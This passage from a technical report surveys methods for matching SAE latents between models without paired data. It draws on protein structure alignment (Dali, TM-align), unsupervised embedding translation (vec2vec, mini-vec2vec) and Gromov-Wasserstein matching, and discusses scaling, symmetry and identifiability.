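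The simplest method may be the closest model for latents. Martínez and colleagues tested a version of their loop that pairs each residue with the nearest residue of the other protein, ignoring order and letting several residues share a partner. It reached the best score of the three methods tested in only about 7% of 79,800 comparisons, but in about 90% of those where the best score was above 13 out of a possible 20. If two structures are alike, pairing the nearest residues puts them in the right order without a rule to enforce it. This version also ran four times as fast as their ordered one.

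The result from Martínez and colleagues is encouraging for latents because it suggests that refining a good match doesn't need order. The large reservation is that they started all their methods from an overlay they had found by dynamic programming along the chain, so their result doesn't show how to find the first overlay without order.

### Trying every rotation

In three dimensions, a program doesn't need a first guess if it tries a fine grid of overlays and finds the best pairing for each. Kolodny and Linial (2004), in *Approximate protein structural alignment in polynomial time*, proved that for a common scoring function such a search comes within ε of the best possible score. For a globular protein of n residues, the running time grows as n¹⁰/ε⁶, so doubling the length multiplies the time by 1,024. Kolodny and Linial say that the method is too slow for everyday use. Its value is theoretical,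 because it shows that a polynomial-time method can find near-optimal answers to a problem that papers on protein alignment often describe as NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it exactly in reasonable time for every input.

A method can keep such guarantees even if it ignores chain order. In *A Parameterized Algorithm for Protein Structure Alignment*, Xu, Jiao and Berger describe an order-free method whose running time is also polynomial in the size of the protein. The time grows exponentially with two ratios of distance thresholds, but these can usually be treated as constants for proteins.

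The number of dimensions rules out a grid search over rotations for networks. A rotation has d(d−1)/2 free parameters, which is 3 in three dimensions and 130,816 in 512. If we tried just two values of each parameter, the number of rotations to test would have about 39,000 digits, three times as many as the number of ways to pair two sets of 4,096 latents. Searching over rotations avoids a search over pairings for proteins, but for latents it would be the larger search.

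Random restarts fail for a related reason. A random rotation in 512 dimensions leaves each latent nearly perpendicular to its true partner. Some unrelated latent will almost always lie closer by chance, so nearly all the first pairs will be wrong. A useful first guess has to come from some pattern in the data.

### Translating words without a dictionary

Machine translation researchers had to find such a pattern in the late 2010s. They worked with word vectors, which place words with similar uses close together, typically in a few hundred dimensions. The vectors of different languages are often arranged similarly, so rotating one language's vectors can bring many words close to their translations.

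Conneau and colleagues found the rotation by training it against a second network, called a discriminator, that tried to tell rotated vectors of one language from real vectors of the other. When the discriminator could no longer do this well, they paired nearby words to make a provisional dictionary and refitted the rotation with Procrustes. Grave, Joulin and Berthet dropped the discriminator and used Wasserstein-Procrustes, which alternates between a transport-style pairing and a rotation. They took their first guess from an easier, relaxed version of the problem of matching internal distances.

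These methods could be fragile. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić reported in 2018 that the adversarial approach failed between distant languages such as English and Finnish. In *mini-vec2vec*, Dar (2025) notes that another method, by Hoshen and Wolf, restarted its search 500 times, and that most word methods rely on clues specific to words, such as their frequency. Both languages also have a limited vocabulary, and most words in one have a counterpart in the other.

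### Translating text embeddings without pairs

A text embedding is a vector that represents a whole passage. Matching the embeddings of two models is harder in one respect than matching words, because there is no fixed list of possible passages. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, took two models, gave each a different million passages, and tried to translate one model's embeddings into the other's space. No passage appeared in both sets. Their method, vec2vec, has no separate first guess. It starts from random weights and trains a neural network to meet several conditions at once:

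- A discriminator should be unable to tell translated embeddings from real ones.
- Translating an embedding into the other space and back should return the original.
- Translation should preserve the similarities between embeddings within a batch.

Removing the second or third condition reduced accuracy on one pair of models from 91% to zero. The method therefore needed to use the internal geometry as well as match the overall distribution.

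For each translated embedding, Jha and colleagues checked whether its nearest neighbour among 8,192 real embeddings came from the same passage. Some of the near-perfect scores mean little, because three of the five main models were built on BERT, an older language model, and their embeddings matched at 99–100% without translation. The 14 translations between models built on different networks are informative, because the untranslated embeddings scored about zero and vec2vec scored 82–100%. On medical records, a kind of text absent from the training data, the same 14 translations scored between 1% and 60%.

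Stability was a bigger problem. With a fixed amount of training, 14 of 15 runs between two related models reached 80% accuracy, but only 3 of 15 runs between unrelated models did. Jha and colleagues reported the best of several runs. Someone who didn't know the true pairs would need a way to recognise the best run.

Dar's mini-vec2vec replaces the adversarial training with a procedure much closer to TM-align's:

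1. Centre each set of embeddings, scale every vector to length one, and group each set into 20 clusters.
2. Match the two sets of cluster centres by comparing the similarities within each set. This is a quadratic assignment problem, but with only 20 items it takes seconds to find a good answer.
3. Describe every embedding by its similarities to the matched centres. These descriptions are comparable across models, so they can be used to find provisional partners.
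4. Repeat the clustering and matching 30 times and join the descriptions, so that no single bad match does too much harm.
5. Pair each embedding with the average of its 50 nearest neighbours in the other set, and fit a rotation with Procrustes.
6. Rotate, find new neighbours, refit and repeat. A final round matches 500 cluster centres to correct any remaining bias.

The sixth step is essentially the nearest-residue loop that Martínez and colleagues tested on proteins. The cluster centres serve the same purpose as secondary structure, giving the program a few landmarks to match before it handles individual points. Dar averages several neighbours because no passage has an exact partner in the other set.

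| | vec2vec | mini-vec2vec |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the first guess | None: random weights, then adversarial training | Matched cluster centres |
| Type of map | Neural network | Linear, close to a rotation |
| Passages per model | 1 million | About 26,000 |
| Computing time per run | 1–7 days on a GPU | Under 10 minutes on a CPU |
| Accuracy between models built on different networks | 82–100% | 96–100% |
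| Stability | 3 of 15 runs between unrelated models reached 80% | Almost identical results in three runs per pair |

The first rotation in mini-vec2vec was rough, with an average cosine between a translated embedding and its true partner of 0.22 to 0.44, depending on the models. Refinement raised this to between 0.48 and 0.70, and runs that started from different first rotations ended at almost the same value. For one pair of models, GTR and GTE, runs often ended at a worse solution, with about 90% accuracy. Using 30 clusters instead of 20 made this rarer but didn't eliminate it. Three runs per pair are too few to reveal rare failures.

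These are strong results for blind matching, and they suggest that adversarial training is unnecessary when the landmarks are good. They also show that a rotation alone can relate the embeddings of quite different models, at least for ordinary English text.

### What a version for latents would need

Both methods align whole embedding spaces, but neither identifies which latent in one dictionary corresponds to which in another. The most direct way to match latents would be to run mini-vec2vec on unpaired activations from two models, apply the resulting rotation to one dictionary's decoder directions, and match them to the other dictionary's with the Hungarian algorithm. It isn't clear that the first step would work. Embedding models are trained to place similar texts close together, which probably helps both models form similar clusters. The residual stream of an ordinary language model has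 no such training, and neither paper tested it.

One could try the same procedure on the latents using only their decoder directions. In some ways, this looks more like translating words than translating passages. A dictionary is a finite list, and many latents may have a single true partner, so there would be less reason to average over neighbours. If unpaired activations were also available, how often each latent fires could be a clue to its partner, as word frequency is in translation.

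The landmarks are the main worry, because even two SAEs trained on the same model can share fewer than half their features, and one may have many latents for a topic that the other covers with a few. Either difference would move the cluster centres, even if the shared features were arranged identically. The pairing step would also have to leave some latents unmatched. TM-align's score could help, since it gives distant pairs almost no weight, but d₀ would need a new value. In 512 dimensions, nearly all unrelated decoder directions are about 1.4 apart, so even a pair only modestly closer than that could be meaningful.

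The procedure can easily be tested on two SAEs trained on the same model, because their decoder directions already share a space. If a random rotation is applied to one of them, the correct overlay is known exactly, without any paired text. The cosines after the procedure's first rotation would show whether the landmarks were good enough. If they stayed at the level of unrelated directions, better refinement would be unlikely to help.

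## Matching by internal distances alone

The searches in the previous section need a rough overlay before they can find good pairs. Dali, a protein aligner that Liisa Holm and Chris Sander published in 1993, can find pairs without one. It compares the distances inside one protein with those inside the other, and rotating either protein doesn't change them. Outside biology, the same idea is usually called Gromov-Wasserstein matching. Researchers have used it to match pictures with words, and people's similarity judgements with those of AI models.

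### How Dali finds matching pieces

A protein's distance matrix has one row and one column per residue, in chain order. The entry in row i and column j is the distance between the alpha-carbons of residues i and j. The matrix determines the protein's shape except for its handedness.

Common structures leave visible patterns in the matrix. Two strands lying side by side produce a stripe of short distances, for example. The stripe is parallel to the diagonal if the strands run in the same direction and at right angles to it if they run in opposite directions. Two proteins with similar folds have similar patterns, but insertions and deletions in the chains shift them to different rows and columns. Dali therefore matches small pieces first. Karim, Al Aziz and colleagues (2015), in *CoMOGrad and PHOG*, summarise the original procedure, and *Exploring protein structural dissimilarity to facilitate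 structure classification* gives the usual fragment length:

1. Cut each chain into overlapping fragments of six residues.
2. For every two fragments in one protein, take the 6-by-6 block of distances between them.
3. Compare the blocks of one protein with the blocks of the other, and keep a scored list of the similar ones.
4. Join compatible matches from the list into a longer alignment.

Each match of two blocks gives 12 candidate correspondences. Suppose the block for residues 10–15 and 40–45 in one protein resembles the block for residues 22–27 and 61–66 in the other. Then residue 10 probably matches 22, residue 11 matches 23, and so on through both fragments. Dali can pair individual residues this way only because the residues in each fragment have an order.

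The comparison still takes a lot of computation. A protein of 150 residues has 145 overlapping fragments and 10,440 pairs of different fragments. Without shortcuts, comparing two such proteins would take about 109 million block comparisons.

### The elastic score

Holm, in *Using DALI for protein structure comparison*, gives the score that Dali tries to maximise:

S = Σᵢ Σⱼ (0.2 − |aᵢⱼ − bᵢⱼ| / mᵢⱼ) · exp(−(mᵢⱼ/20)²)

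The sums run over the matched residues only. The distance between residues i and j in the first protein is aᵢⱼ, the distance between their partners in the second is bᵢⱼ, and the average of the two is mᵢⱼ, all in ångströms. When i and j are the same residue, the distances are zero and the term counts as 0.2.

The first factor is positive when the two distances differ by less than 20% of their average. Neighbouring strands in a sheet are about 5 ångströms apart, so a difference of less than 1 ångström gives a positive score. At 10 ångströms, a typical distance between packed helices, the limit is 2 ångströms.

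The second factor gradually reduces the weight of longer distances. The weight is 94% at a distance of 5 ångströms, 78% at 10, 37% at 20 and 2% at 40. Holm chose the 20-ångström scale to fit the size of a typical domain, which is a part of a protein that folds more or less independently.

Biologists call this score elastic because it tolerates bending. Some proteins have two domains joined by a hinge, which may be open in one structure and closed in the other, so that no single rotation overlays both domains. Dali can still align the whole protein, because the distances within each domain agree and the distances between the domains have little weight in the score.

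### Assembling the alignment

Many matches on the list conflict, and the value of each depends on which others the program accepts. The original Dali handled this with Monte Carlo optimisation, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse alignment to avoid getting stuck on a poor one.

A later version adds a more systematic method called branch and bound. It matches whole helices and strands, without gaps, and ignores the loops between them. The program starts with every possible pairing allowed. It computes an upper limit on the score by giving each pair of segments in one protein its best possible partners in the other, even if different pairs need contradictory partners. It then splits the possibilities in two, with one part requiring a particular pairing and the other forbidding it, and computes a limit for each. It continues with whichever part has the highest limit. Once that part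 contains only one alignment, no other alignment can score higher.

This guarantee covers only the simplified problem of aligning helices and strands. Dali then restores the loops and refines the full alignment by Monte Carlo, which has no such guarantee. Holm cites a benchmark on small proteins in which Dali's solutions were close to optimal. Protein size is still a limit. In *Dali server*, Holm (2022) cut a few predicted proteins with more than 200 helices and strands into two pieces to fit the program's arrays.

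A simpler version of the problem replaces distances with contacts. A contact map records only whether two residues lie within a cutoff distance, often about 8 ångströms. The contact-map overlap of an alignment is the number of contacting residue pairs in one protein that are aligned with contacting pairs in the other. Finding the alignment with the largest overlap is NP-hard, even when the alignment must keep both chains in order. *Dynamics based alignment of proteins* says that aligning full distance matrices, as Dali does, is also NP-hard.

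Chain order therefore helps much less here than in TM-align, where the overlay gives each possible pair of residues a fixed score. Without an overlay, a pair's score depends on how well its distances to the other matched pairs agree between the two proteins.

### The same problem for latents

For two dictionaries of n latents each, let aᵢₖ be the distance between latents i and k in the first and bⱼₗ the distance between latents j and l in the second. If every latent has exactly one partner, the task is to find the pairing π that minimises

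Σᵢ Σₖ (aᵢₖ − b_π(i)π(k))²

This is the quadratic assignment problem, since each term depends on the partners of both i and k. Expanding the square gives Σa² + Σb² − 2 Σ aᵢₖ b_π(i)π(k). The first two sums are the same for every pairing, so the best pairing maximizes the last sum. Contact-map overlap has the same form, with tables of zeros and ones in place of distances.

Gromov-Wasserstein matching replaces the pairing with weights. Each latent in the first dictionary has a total weight of 1/n to distribute, and each latent in the second must receive 1/m, where m is the size of the second dictionary. If pᵢⱼ is the weight on the match between i and j, the method minimises

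Σᵢⱼₖₗ (aᵢₖ − bⱼₗ)² pᵢⱼ pₖₗ

The weights allow dictionaries of different sizes to be compared, and they can change gradually, which helps a computer search. The problem is still hard in general because the total is not convex in the weights.

Dali's score also depends on pairs of matches, but it differs from plain Gromov-Wasserstein matching in three ways. First, Dali adds up rewards, so it can leave out residues that have no good partner and keep the part that the two proteins share. Gromov-Wasserstein matching adds up penalties. If it could leave latents out, matching nothing would give the lowest total penalty, so it requires all the weight to be matched. (Unbalanced versions, which a later section covers, penalize unmatched weight instead.) Second, Dali measures error relative to distance, whereas the squared differences in Gromov-Wasserstein matching treat an error of 1 the same at any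 distance. Third, Dali gives less weight to long distances.

### A worked example

Structure A is a triangle with d(1,2) = 3, d(1,3) = 4 and d(2,3) = 5. Structure B has d(x,y) = 5.1, d(x,z) = 2.9 and d(y,z) = 4.2. There are only six ways to match the points of A to the points of B, so we can score them all. The table counts each pair of points once and leaves out the 0.2 that Dali adds for each matched point. For Dali, the distances are in ångströms.

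| Partners of 1, 2, 3 | Distances in B set against 3, 4, 5 | Sum of squared differences | Dali score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 5.1, 2.9, 4.2 | 6.26 | −0.40 |
| x, z, y | 2.9, 5.1, 4.2 | 1.86 | 0.15 |
| y, x, z | 5.1, 4.2, 2.9 | 8.86 | −0.48 |
| y, z, x | 4.2, 5.1, 2.9 | 7.06 | −0.49 |
| **z, x, y** | **2.9, 4.2, 5.1** | **0.06** | **0.48** |
| z, y, x | 4.2, 2.9, 5.1 | 2.66 | −0.08 |

Both measures give the same best pairing, with 1 matched to z, 2 to x and 3 to y. They differ slightly on which pairing is worst.

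They can also disagree about the best matching when each structure has a part that the other lacks. Suppose A gains a point 4 at distances 6, 8 and 7 from points 1, 2 and 3, and B gains an unrelated point w at distances 10, 11 and 12 from x, y and z. The one-to-one version of the squared-difference method must match all four points. Its best (lowest-scoring) choice matches 4 with w but also swaps the partners of points 1 and 2, which spoils a nearly perfect match of the original three points. The swapped pairing scores 49.86, while keeping the three original matches scores 56.06.

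Dali's best-scoring alignment is still the correct one, which leaves out both point 4 and w. The distances from point 4 all differ from the corresponding distances from w by more than 20%, so matching the two points would lower the score.

This matters for dictionaries because two SAEs often share only some of their latents, and a method that has to match every latent could mismatch the shared ones.

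### Pictures and words

The most direct test of this approach on neural networks is *It's a (Blind) Match!* (2025), an earlier paper by the *Rosetta Stone* study's lead author. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers tried to match classes of images with the words for them. For a class such as "cat", they averaged a vision model's embeddings of many cat pictures and a language model's embeddings of several phrases about cats. The matcher received the distances between the image classes and the distances between the text classes, with no indication of which belonged together. They used 27 language models, 32 or 33 vision models (the paper gives both figures) and four image datasets.

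With ten classes there are about 3.6 million pairings, so Schnaus and colleagues could check every one and find the best. Most vision models did better than the 10% accuracy expected by chance. With one common language model, the highest accuracy they report on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, was 80%. Accuracy reached 100% on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes, with a different language model. Both results came from DINOv2, a family of vision models trained on images alone. The type of training mattered more than model size, and larger models weren't consistently better.

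These experiments also distinguish failures where the search misses the best-scoring pairing from failures where the best-scoring pairing is itself wrong.

Local solvers often got stuck before reaching the lowest-cost pairing, even with only ten items to match. For DINOv2 and the language model All-Roberta-large-v1, the lowest-cost pairing on CIFAR-10 was entirely correct, but a standard soft Gromov-Wasserstein solver never found it in 20 runs and averaged 33.5% accuracy. Another widely used local method averaged 38%.

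The lowest-cost pairing can also be wrong. For CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, and a different language model, it was only 20.5% correct on average on CIFAR-10. In four of 12 combinations of models and datasets, a method that missed the lowest cost was more accurate than one that reached it. A better solver can't fix this, because the wrong pairs fit the distances better than the correct ones.

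Schnaus and colleagues also found that the true pairing gives better agreement than shuffled ones, and that agreement fell steadily as they shuffled more pairs. The same happened, with weaker agreement, for untrained vision networks and raw pixel values. They suggest that images of related things often have similar colours, such as green backgrounds behind animals. So some of the shared structure may come from the images rather than from anything the networks learned.

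#### The solver and larger problems

For more than ten classes, Schnaus and colleagues adapted the Hahn-Grant solver from operations research. It gradually moves cost out of the terms that depend on pairs of matches, first into terms that depend on single matches and then into a constant. No pairing can have a lower cost than that constant, so if the solver finds a pairing whose cost equals it, that pairing is proven to be the best. Dali's branch and bound uses the same kind of argument, but with an upper limit on score instead of a lower limit on cost.

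Each round solves n² + 1 linear assignment problems, so the running time grows as n⁵. The new version needs memory proportional to n³, compared with n⁴ for the original. On one series of test problems, it proved its answers optimal up to 40 classes. The other solvers had all stopped reaching the optimum by 20 classes, and Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, returned no result within 90 minutes on problems with more than 40. At 100 classes, a large gap remained between the best pairing found and the proven limit.

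Accuracy was high with few classes and fell as the number grew, and most of the accurate matches involved fewer than 40 classes. CLIP did best at most sizes, possibly because it was trained on captions, so its success is weaker evidence that vision and language models develop the same structure independently. DINOv2 did well with ten broad classes, but its accuracy dropped sharply on the finer classes of CIFAR-100.

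These larger results are best cases, because Schnaus and colleagues used the true pairing to choose the classes. For each size from 10 to 100, they searched for the ten sets of classes whose image distances agreed best with their text distances under the true pairing, then hid the pairing and tried to recover it. This shows that well-matched subsets exist, but choosing them this way requires already knowing the pairing. A random set of classes would probably give worse results.

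In another experiment, closer to real use, Schnaus and colleagues grouped unlabelled CIFAR-10 images into ten clusters, matched the cluster centres to the ten class names, and labelled each image with its cluster's name. The best combination of models labelled 51.1% of images correctly and the worst 26.8%, compared with 10% by chance. The clusters were imperfect, so with one vision model, even the correct matching of clusters to names would have labelled only 84.6% of images correctly.

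### Colours and objects

Psychologists have a similar problem when they compare people with models. They usually correlate two tables of similarities, assuming that "red" in one table corresponds to "red" in the other. Blind matching is stricter because the method has to work out which colours correspond.

Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, applied Gromov-Wasserstein alignment to 93 colours. They averaged similarity ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the same pairs, giving each colour as a numerical code. They also computed distances in two standard colour spaces: RGB, which describes the mix of light on a screen, and LAB, which aims to reflect perceived differences. For each comparison, they ran a soft Gromov-Wasserstein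 solver 500 times and kept the run with the lowest objective value.

| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Correlation with known pairs | Colours matched blind |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB colour space | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB colour space | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

Random matching would get about 1.1% of the colours right. The correlations for GPT-4 and LAB are close, but blind matching almost fully succeeds for one and almost fully fails for the other. A high correlation can come from broad contrasts, such as blues being unlike yellows, while telling 93 colours apart depends on small differences. High similarity scores between two models are therefore weak evidence that anyone could match their features blind.

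The GPT-4 result compares ratings, not internal activations, so GPT-4 may have learned how people describe colours without arranging them the same way internally.

Objects were much harder to match. In *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks*, Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) compared 27 vision networks with people on pictures of 1,854 objects. The human data came from 4.7 million choices of the odd one out among three pictures. For the networks, they used distances between final-layer embeddings, so the study does compare internal representations, though still of inputs rather than latents.

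Three CLIP models matched around 20% of objects correctly, compared with about 0.05% by chance, and one of them reached 26.2%. The same models placed about half of the objects in the right category, such as "vehicle" or "food", compared with about 15% by chance. Some networks trained to predict labels matched around 10% of objects. Networks trained on images without labels or captions did no better than chance, although some had correlations of about 0.4 with the human data, compared with about 0.5 for CLIP.

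Many of the other networks trained with labels or captions also scored near chance when Takahashi and colleagues chose the run with the lowest cost. But most of these networks had at least one run among the same 500 that matched about 10% of objects. Takahashi and colleagues report this figure as a supplement because the lowest-cost run can be unrepresentative. The search therefore found better matches, but identifying them requires knowing the true pairs, and a blind matcher knows only the cost of each run.

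It would help to know whether the true pairing has a lower objective value than the best pairing found. If it does, the search has failed and a better solver might succeed. If its value is higher, a wrong pairing fits the distances better than the true one.

### From hundreds of residues to thousands of latents

Most proteins that biologists align have a few hundred residues, while the dictionaries mentioned so far have between 512 and about 131,000 latents. Exact methods can't scale to that range. If running time grows as n⁵, a calculation that takes an hour for 40 items would take more than a million years for 4,096.

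Soft solvers scale much better, though memory used to limit them. *Scalable unsupervised alignment of general metric and non-metric structures* (Vedula, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) reports that a standard solver on a high-end graphics processor ran out of memory above 25,000 points. The distance matrix for 131,072 latents has 17 billion entries, or about 69 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, and the table of match weights is the same size. The paper avoids solving the full problem by training two neural networks, one for each set of points, to map the points into a shared space, where solving an ordinary transport problem gives the matches. Once the networks are trained, matching new points requires only mapping them into this space and solving the transport problem.

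The solver in *Gromov-Wasserstein at Scale, Beyond Squared Norms* (Houry, Feydy and Vialard, 2026) handles more than 100,000 points directly. On a laptop with a modest graphics card, it matched shapes with 10,000 points in five seconds, 100,000 points in 196 seconds and 177,000 points in 355 seconds. It never stores the full table of weights, so its memory use grows only in proportion to the number of points.

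Their method brings the overlay back in another form. When the distances are squared, the solver alternates between two steps:

1. Given a linear map Γ between the two spaces, apply it to one set of points and find the best transport weights pᵢⱼ.
2. Given the weights, set Γ = Σᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ xᵢyⱼᵀ and return to step 1.

The matrix in the second step is the cross-covariance that the Kabsch algorithm uses. Kabsch turns it into a rotation, whereas this solver uses it as it is. The first step also accounts for each point's distance from the centre. If those distances are all equal, the quantity to maximise when alternating between pairs and a rotation is the sum of this matrix's singular values, σ₁ + … + σ_d. When matching squared distances, it is σ₁² + … + σ_d², which gives more influence to the directions in which the points vary most. Houry and colleagues also find that squared distances favour lining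 up these main directions and are sensitive to outliers. Their solver therefore accepts ordinary distances and several other measures, after placing the points in a new space where those measures become squared distances.

Working from distances still involves the difficult step of finding an overlay, but hides it inside the calculation. The loop can still stop at a poor answer, as Houry and colleagues point out. They tried 500 random starts on two poses of a human body and reached 25 different solutions, most of which mismatched body parts. The best solution attracted more starts than any other, which is encouraging. For a large example, though, they supplied five known pairs of points, at the top of the head and the ends of the limbs, to steer the solver to the right answer.

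It isn't clear how well this would work on latents. The tests used three-dimensional shapes, and most runs described them with 20 numbers per point, which kept 80–90% of the variation. Decoder directions in a 512-dimensional model may need many more. Γ would then have up to 262,144 entries, and random starts would probably be much less likely to land near the right solution. The method is fast, so trying it on latents would take little compute, but no current solver can both handle a whole dictionary and prove that it has found the best match.

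### What could replace the fragments

Dali gets its starting matches from six-residue fragments of the protein chain. Latents have no chain, so they can't be matched this way, but Dali's score doesn't require one. *Discriminative structural approaches for enzyme active-site prediction*, for example, applies the formula to small groups of atoms around the active sites of enzymes. *Projections for fast protein structure retrieval* points out that Dali in effect matches residues with similar spatial neighbourhoods, because long distances contribute little to the score. This suggests using neighbourhoods directly.

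For latents, a neighbourhood could be one latent and its five nearest neighbours by decoder direction. The program would compare the 15 distances inside each neighbourhood with those inside each neighbourhood of the other dictionary. Since the neighbours have no order, it would have to try all 120 ways of pairing them. With 4,096 latents in each dictionary, this requires about 2 billion small comparisons, which a computer can manage. The program could then join overlapping matches using a Monte Carlo search, as Dali does, keeping those that pair their shared latents the same way.

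Dali's constants would have to change first. The distance between unrelated decoder directions in 512 dimensions typically varies by only about 2% around 1.4. Two such distances therefore nearly always agree within Dali's 20% tolerance, and a random matching of random directions would get almost 90% of the highest possible score from the first factor. That tolerance would need to be perhaps ten times smaller. The weighting should also favour pairs of latents that are clearly closer than 1.4, since they carry most of the information about local shape. Another option is to match the ranking of distances instead of their sizes, as Vedula and colleagues propose for data whose distances aren't directly comparable.

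Missing latents are a more serious problem. If each latent in one dictionary independently has a 50% chance of having a counterpart in the other, all six members of a neighbourhood have counterparts only one time in 64, which leaves about 64 usable neighbourhoods out of 4,096. If the chance is 30%, the share Paulo and Belrose found for large dictionaries, only about three remain.

Accepting partial matches, in which the central latent and any three of its neighbours are enough, would raise the expected numbers to about 1,000 and 200. But four latents have only six distances between them, so more neighbourhoods would look alike by chance. The other dictionary's unshared latents also push some true counterparts off its lists of nearest neighbours, so the program would have to search longer lists. Real latents are unlikely to be shared independently, and if shared ones tend to cluster together,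 the numbers would be higher.

Larger landmarks, like the cluster centres in mini-vec2vec, are an alternative. A program could group each dictionary into about 40 clusters, match the centres with the exact solver of Schnaus and colleagues, and use those matches to start the fast, approximate solver of Houry and colleagues. The exact solver proves its answer, but the proof would cover only the cluster centres, and unshared latents could still shift those.

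Unpaired activations could also define neighbourhoods by grouping latents that are often active together. These groups depend on how the models process text as well as on decoder geometry. They could guide the matching when decoder distances are too similar to help, because a quadratic assignment can use any table that compares latents within one dictionary.

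## When several matchings fit equally well

Suppose a triangle has corners a, b and c, with sides ab and ac of length 3 and side bc of length 2. In an unlabelled copy, a matches the corner where the two sides of length 3 meet. But b could match either of the other two corners. Both pairings reproduce all three distances exactly, so even a perfect search can't distinguish between them.

Near-ties also cause trouble if there is any noise. Suppose ab is 3.0 and ac is 3.1, and small errors turn the corresponding sides of the second triangle into 3.08 and 3.02. The correct pairing has a squared error of 0.0128, while swapping b and c gives 0.0008, so even a perfect search would return the wrong pairing. Something similar may explain why some of the exact solutions that Schnaus and colleagues found matched pictures with the wrong words.

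### Repeats in proteins

Many proteins have this problem because they contain several copies of the same unit. In *Analyzing the symmetrical arrangement of structural repeats in proteins with CE-Symm*, Bliven, Lafita and colleagues (2019) report repeats in 25.8% of a benchmark of 1,007 protein domains. The TIM barrel, for example, is a closed ring that typically has eight strand-and-helix units. Once two of these barrels are aligned, rotating one by an eighth of a turn moves each unit onto the next and gives another good alignment.

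Mayr, Domingues and Lackner (2007), in *Comparative Analysis of Protein Structure Alignments*, ran six programs on two enzymes with this fold. The programs paired the units differently, so their alignments ran parallel, about 30 residues (one unit) apart. The two chains are also circular permutations of each other, which made the task harder. Dali returned more than one solution for 124 of 355 pairs of distantly related proteins. Dali and another program, CE, agreed on 59% of aligned positions on average, and for 8% of the pairs their alignments had almost nothing in common, even allowing for shifts of up to four residues. Leaving out the 124 ambiguous pairs improved agreement only in some cases, so the programs must also disagree for other reasons.

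Structural alignment methods disagree partly because they measure similarity differently. *The Structural Alignment Between 2 Proteins* (Godzik, 1996) compared published and new alignments of proteins with similar structures but unrelated sequences, to see whether each pair had a unique alignment. Alignments that minimised RMSD differed strongly from those based on how residues pack together, and different alignments of the same pair could disagree at every position. Even under a single measure, many alignments often scored almost as well as the best one. Some measures gave unique alignments in parts of a protein, especially measures that used the positions of side chains instead of alpha-carbons. More information about each residue can therefore help decide between alignments that fit the backbone equally well.

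Chain order can also break ties between protein alignments, but latents have no such order. *A comprehensive analysis of non-sequential alignments between all protein structures* lists all alignments of similar length for each pair of proteins and classes the pair as sequential if any of them follows chain order.

Checking a dictionary for internal symmetry could help show in advance where ties are likely. The CE-Symm program does this for proteins by aligning a protein with itself, excluding the trivial match of every residue with itself. At its default threshold, it detected 76% of the symmetric domains in the benchmark, with a false-positive rate of 2.5%. A similar check on a dictionary would look for a rearrangement of its latents that leaves the distances between them almost unchanged. Any latents moved by that rearrangement would be hard to match from geometry alone.

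### When the data determine the match

Syrota and colleagues work out exactly when blind matching has a unique answer. Their theory concerns representations of inputs, not latents. It builds on the view, described earlier, of two models as two coordinate systems on the same surface of data, which it assumes to be smooth. If f_a converts model a's coordinates into a data point, and f_b does the same for model b, then the correct alignment is

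A = f_b⁻¹ ∘ f_a

which goes from a's coordinates to the data point and from there to b's coordinates.

Suppose the data have a symmetry S, a way of moving points around the surface that preserves the distances between them and how densely they are packed. A blind method uses only distances and density, so f_b⁻¹ ∘ S ∘ f_a fits exactly as well as A. Syrota and colleagues prove that every perfectly fitting map has this form. The alignment is therefore identifiable if and only if the data's only symmetry is the one that leaves every point in place.

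Their main example is data on a sphere. If the data are spread evenly, any rotation is a symmetry and blind matching can't work. Concentrating the data around one point leaves only the rotations about the axis through that point and some reflections. A second, smaller concentration away from the axis removes the rotations but leaves one reflection, and a third concentration off the mirror plane removes that reflection too.

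The same argument works on other surfaces and shows that asymmetry is generic. An arbitrarily small change to the data distribution can destroy every symmetry, and if the distribution has no symmetry, a small enough change can't create one. Invertible matrices are generic in the same sense, but some are so close to singular that calculations with them are unreliable. Data can likewise be so nearly symmetric that a finite sample doesn't reveal the asymmetry.

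Symmetry does no harm in the easier case of shuffled inputs, because the sample's chance irregularities appear in both models and make it possible to tell the points apart. Two separate samples have different irregularities, so the matching can rely only on the distribution itself. Two SAE dictionaries probably fall between these cases. Latents that both SAEs learned almost identically resemble a shuffled copy, while latents that cover the same range of meanings at different points are more like separate samples.

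### Measuring distance through the decoder

The theory requires distances that are the same in both models, but ordinary Euclidean distances may differ. One image model might spread handwritten 1s over a large region of its space and squeeze the 8s into a small one, while another does the reverse. Both could reconstruct the images equally well.

Syrota and colleagues instead use the pullback distance. Each point on a path between two representations decodes into an image, and the path's length is the total change in the image along it. The pullback distance is the length of the shortest path. A small step v has length ‖Jv‖, where J is the decoder's Jacobian at that point. Two models that describe the same images give the same distances, even if they stretch their representation spaces differently. In practice, Syrota and colleagues measure along straight lines instead of searching for the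 shortest path, and average over eight decoders per model.

They tested this on variational autoencoders, which compress each image into a short vector and reconstruct the image from it. Training pushes the vectors towards a chosen distribution, called the prior. Pullback distances correlated above 0.97 between models with different priors on two standard image sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (clothes). Euclidean distances correlated at 0.71 and 0.61.

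Language models have no decoder that turns a residual-stream vector back into the text it came from. One could instead measure how much a step changes the model's next-word probabilities, but the paper doesn't test language models.

### Sorted lists of distances

Gromov-Wasserstein matching remains non-convex even when the answer is unique, so Syrota and colleagues begin with an easier problem. For each point, they take the distribution of its distances to all the others. Matching points must have the same distribution, and comparing two distributions only requires sorting both lists of distances and comparing them entry by entry. This gives every possible pair a fixed mismatch score, so finding the best matching is a linear program with no poor local solutions. This method is enough for the 3-4-5 triangle at the start of the report, because each corner has a different pair of distances.

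The lists omit which distance belongs to which point, so two points can have the same list without being partners. In the triangle with two equal sides, b and c have the same list, but this can also happen without symmetry. The full method, NGMA, therefore starts from the lists and gradually shifts the weight to Gromov-Wasserstein matching. It then fits a neural network in each direction to the resulting pairs and refits both networks on the pairs where they agree.

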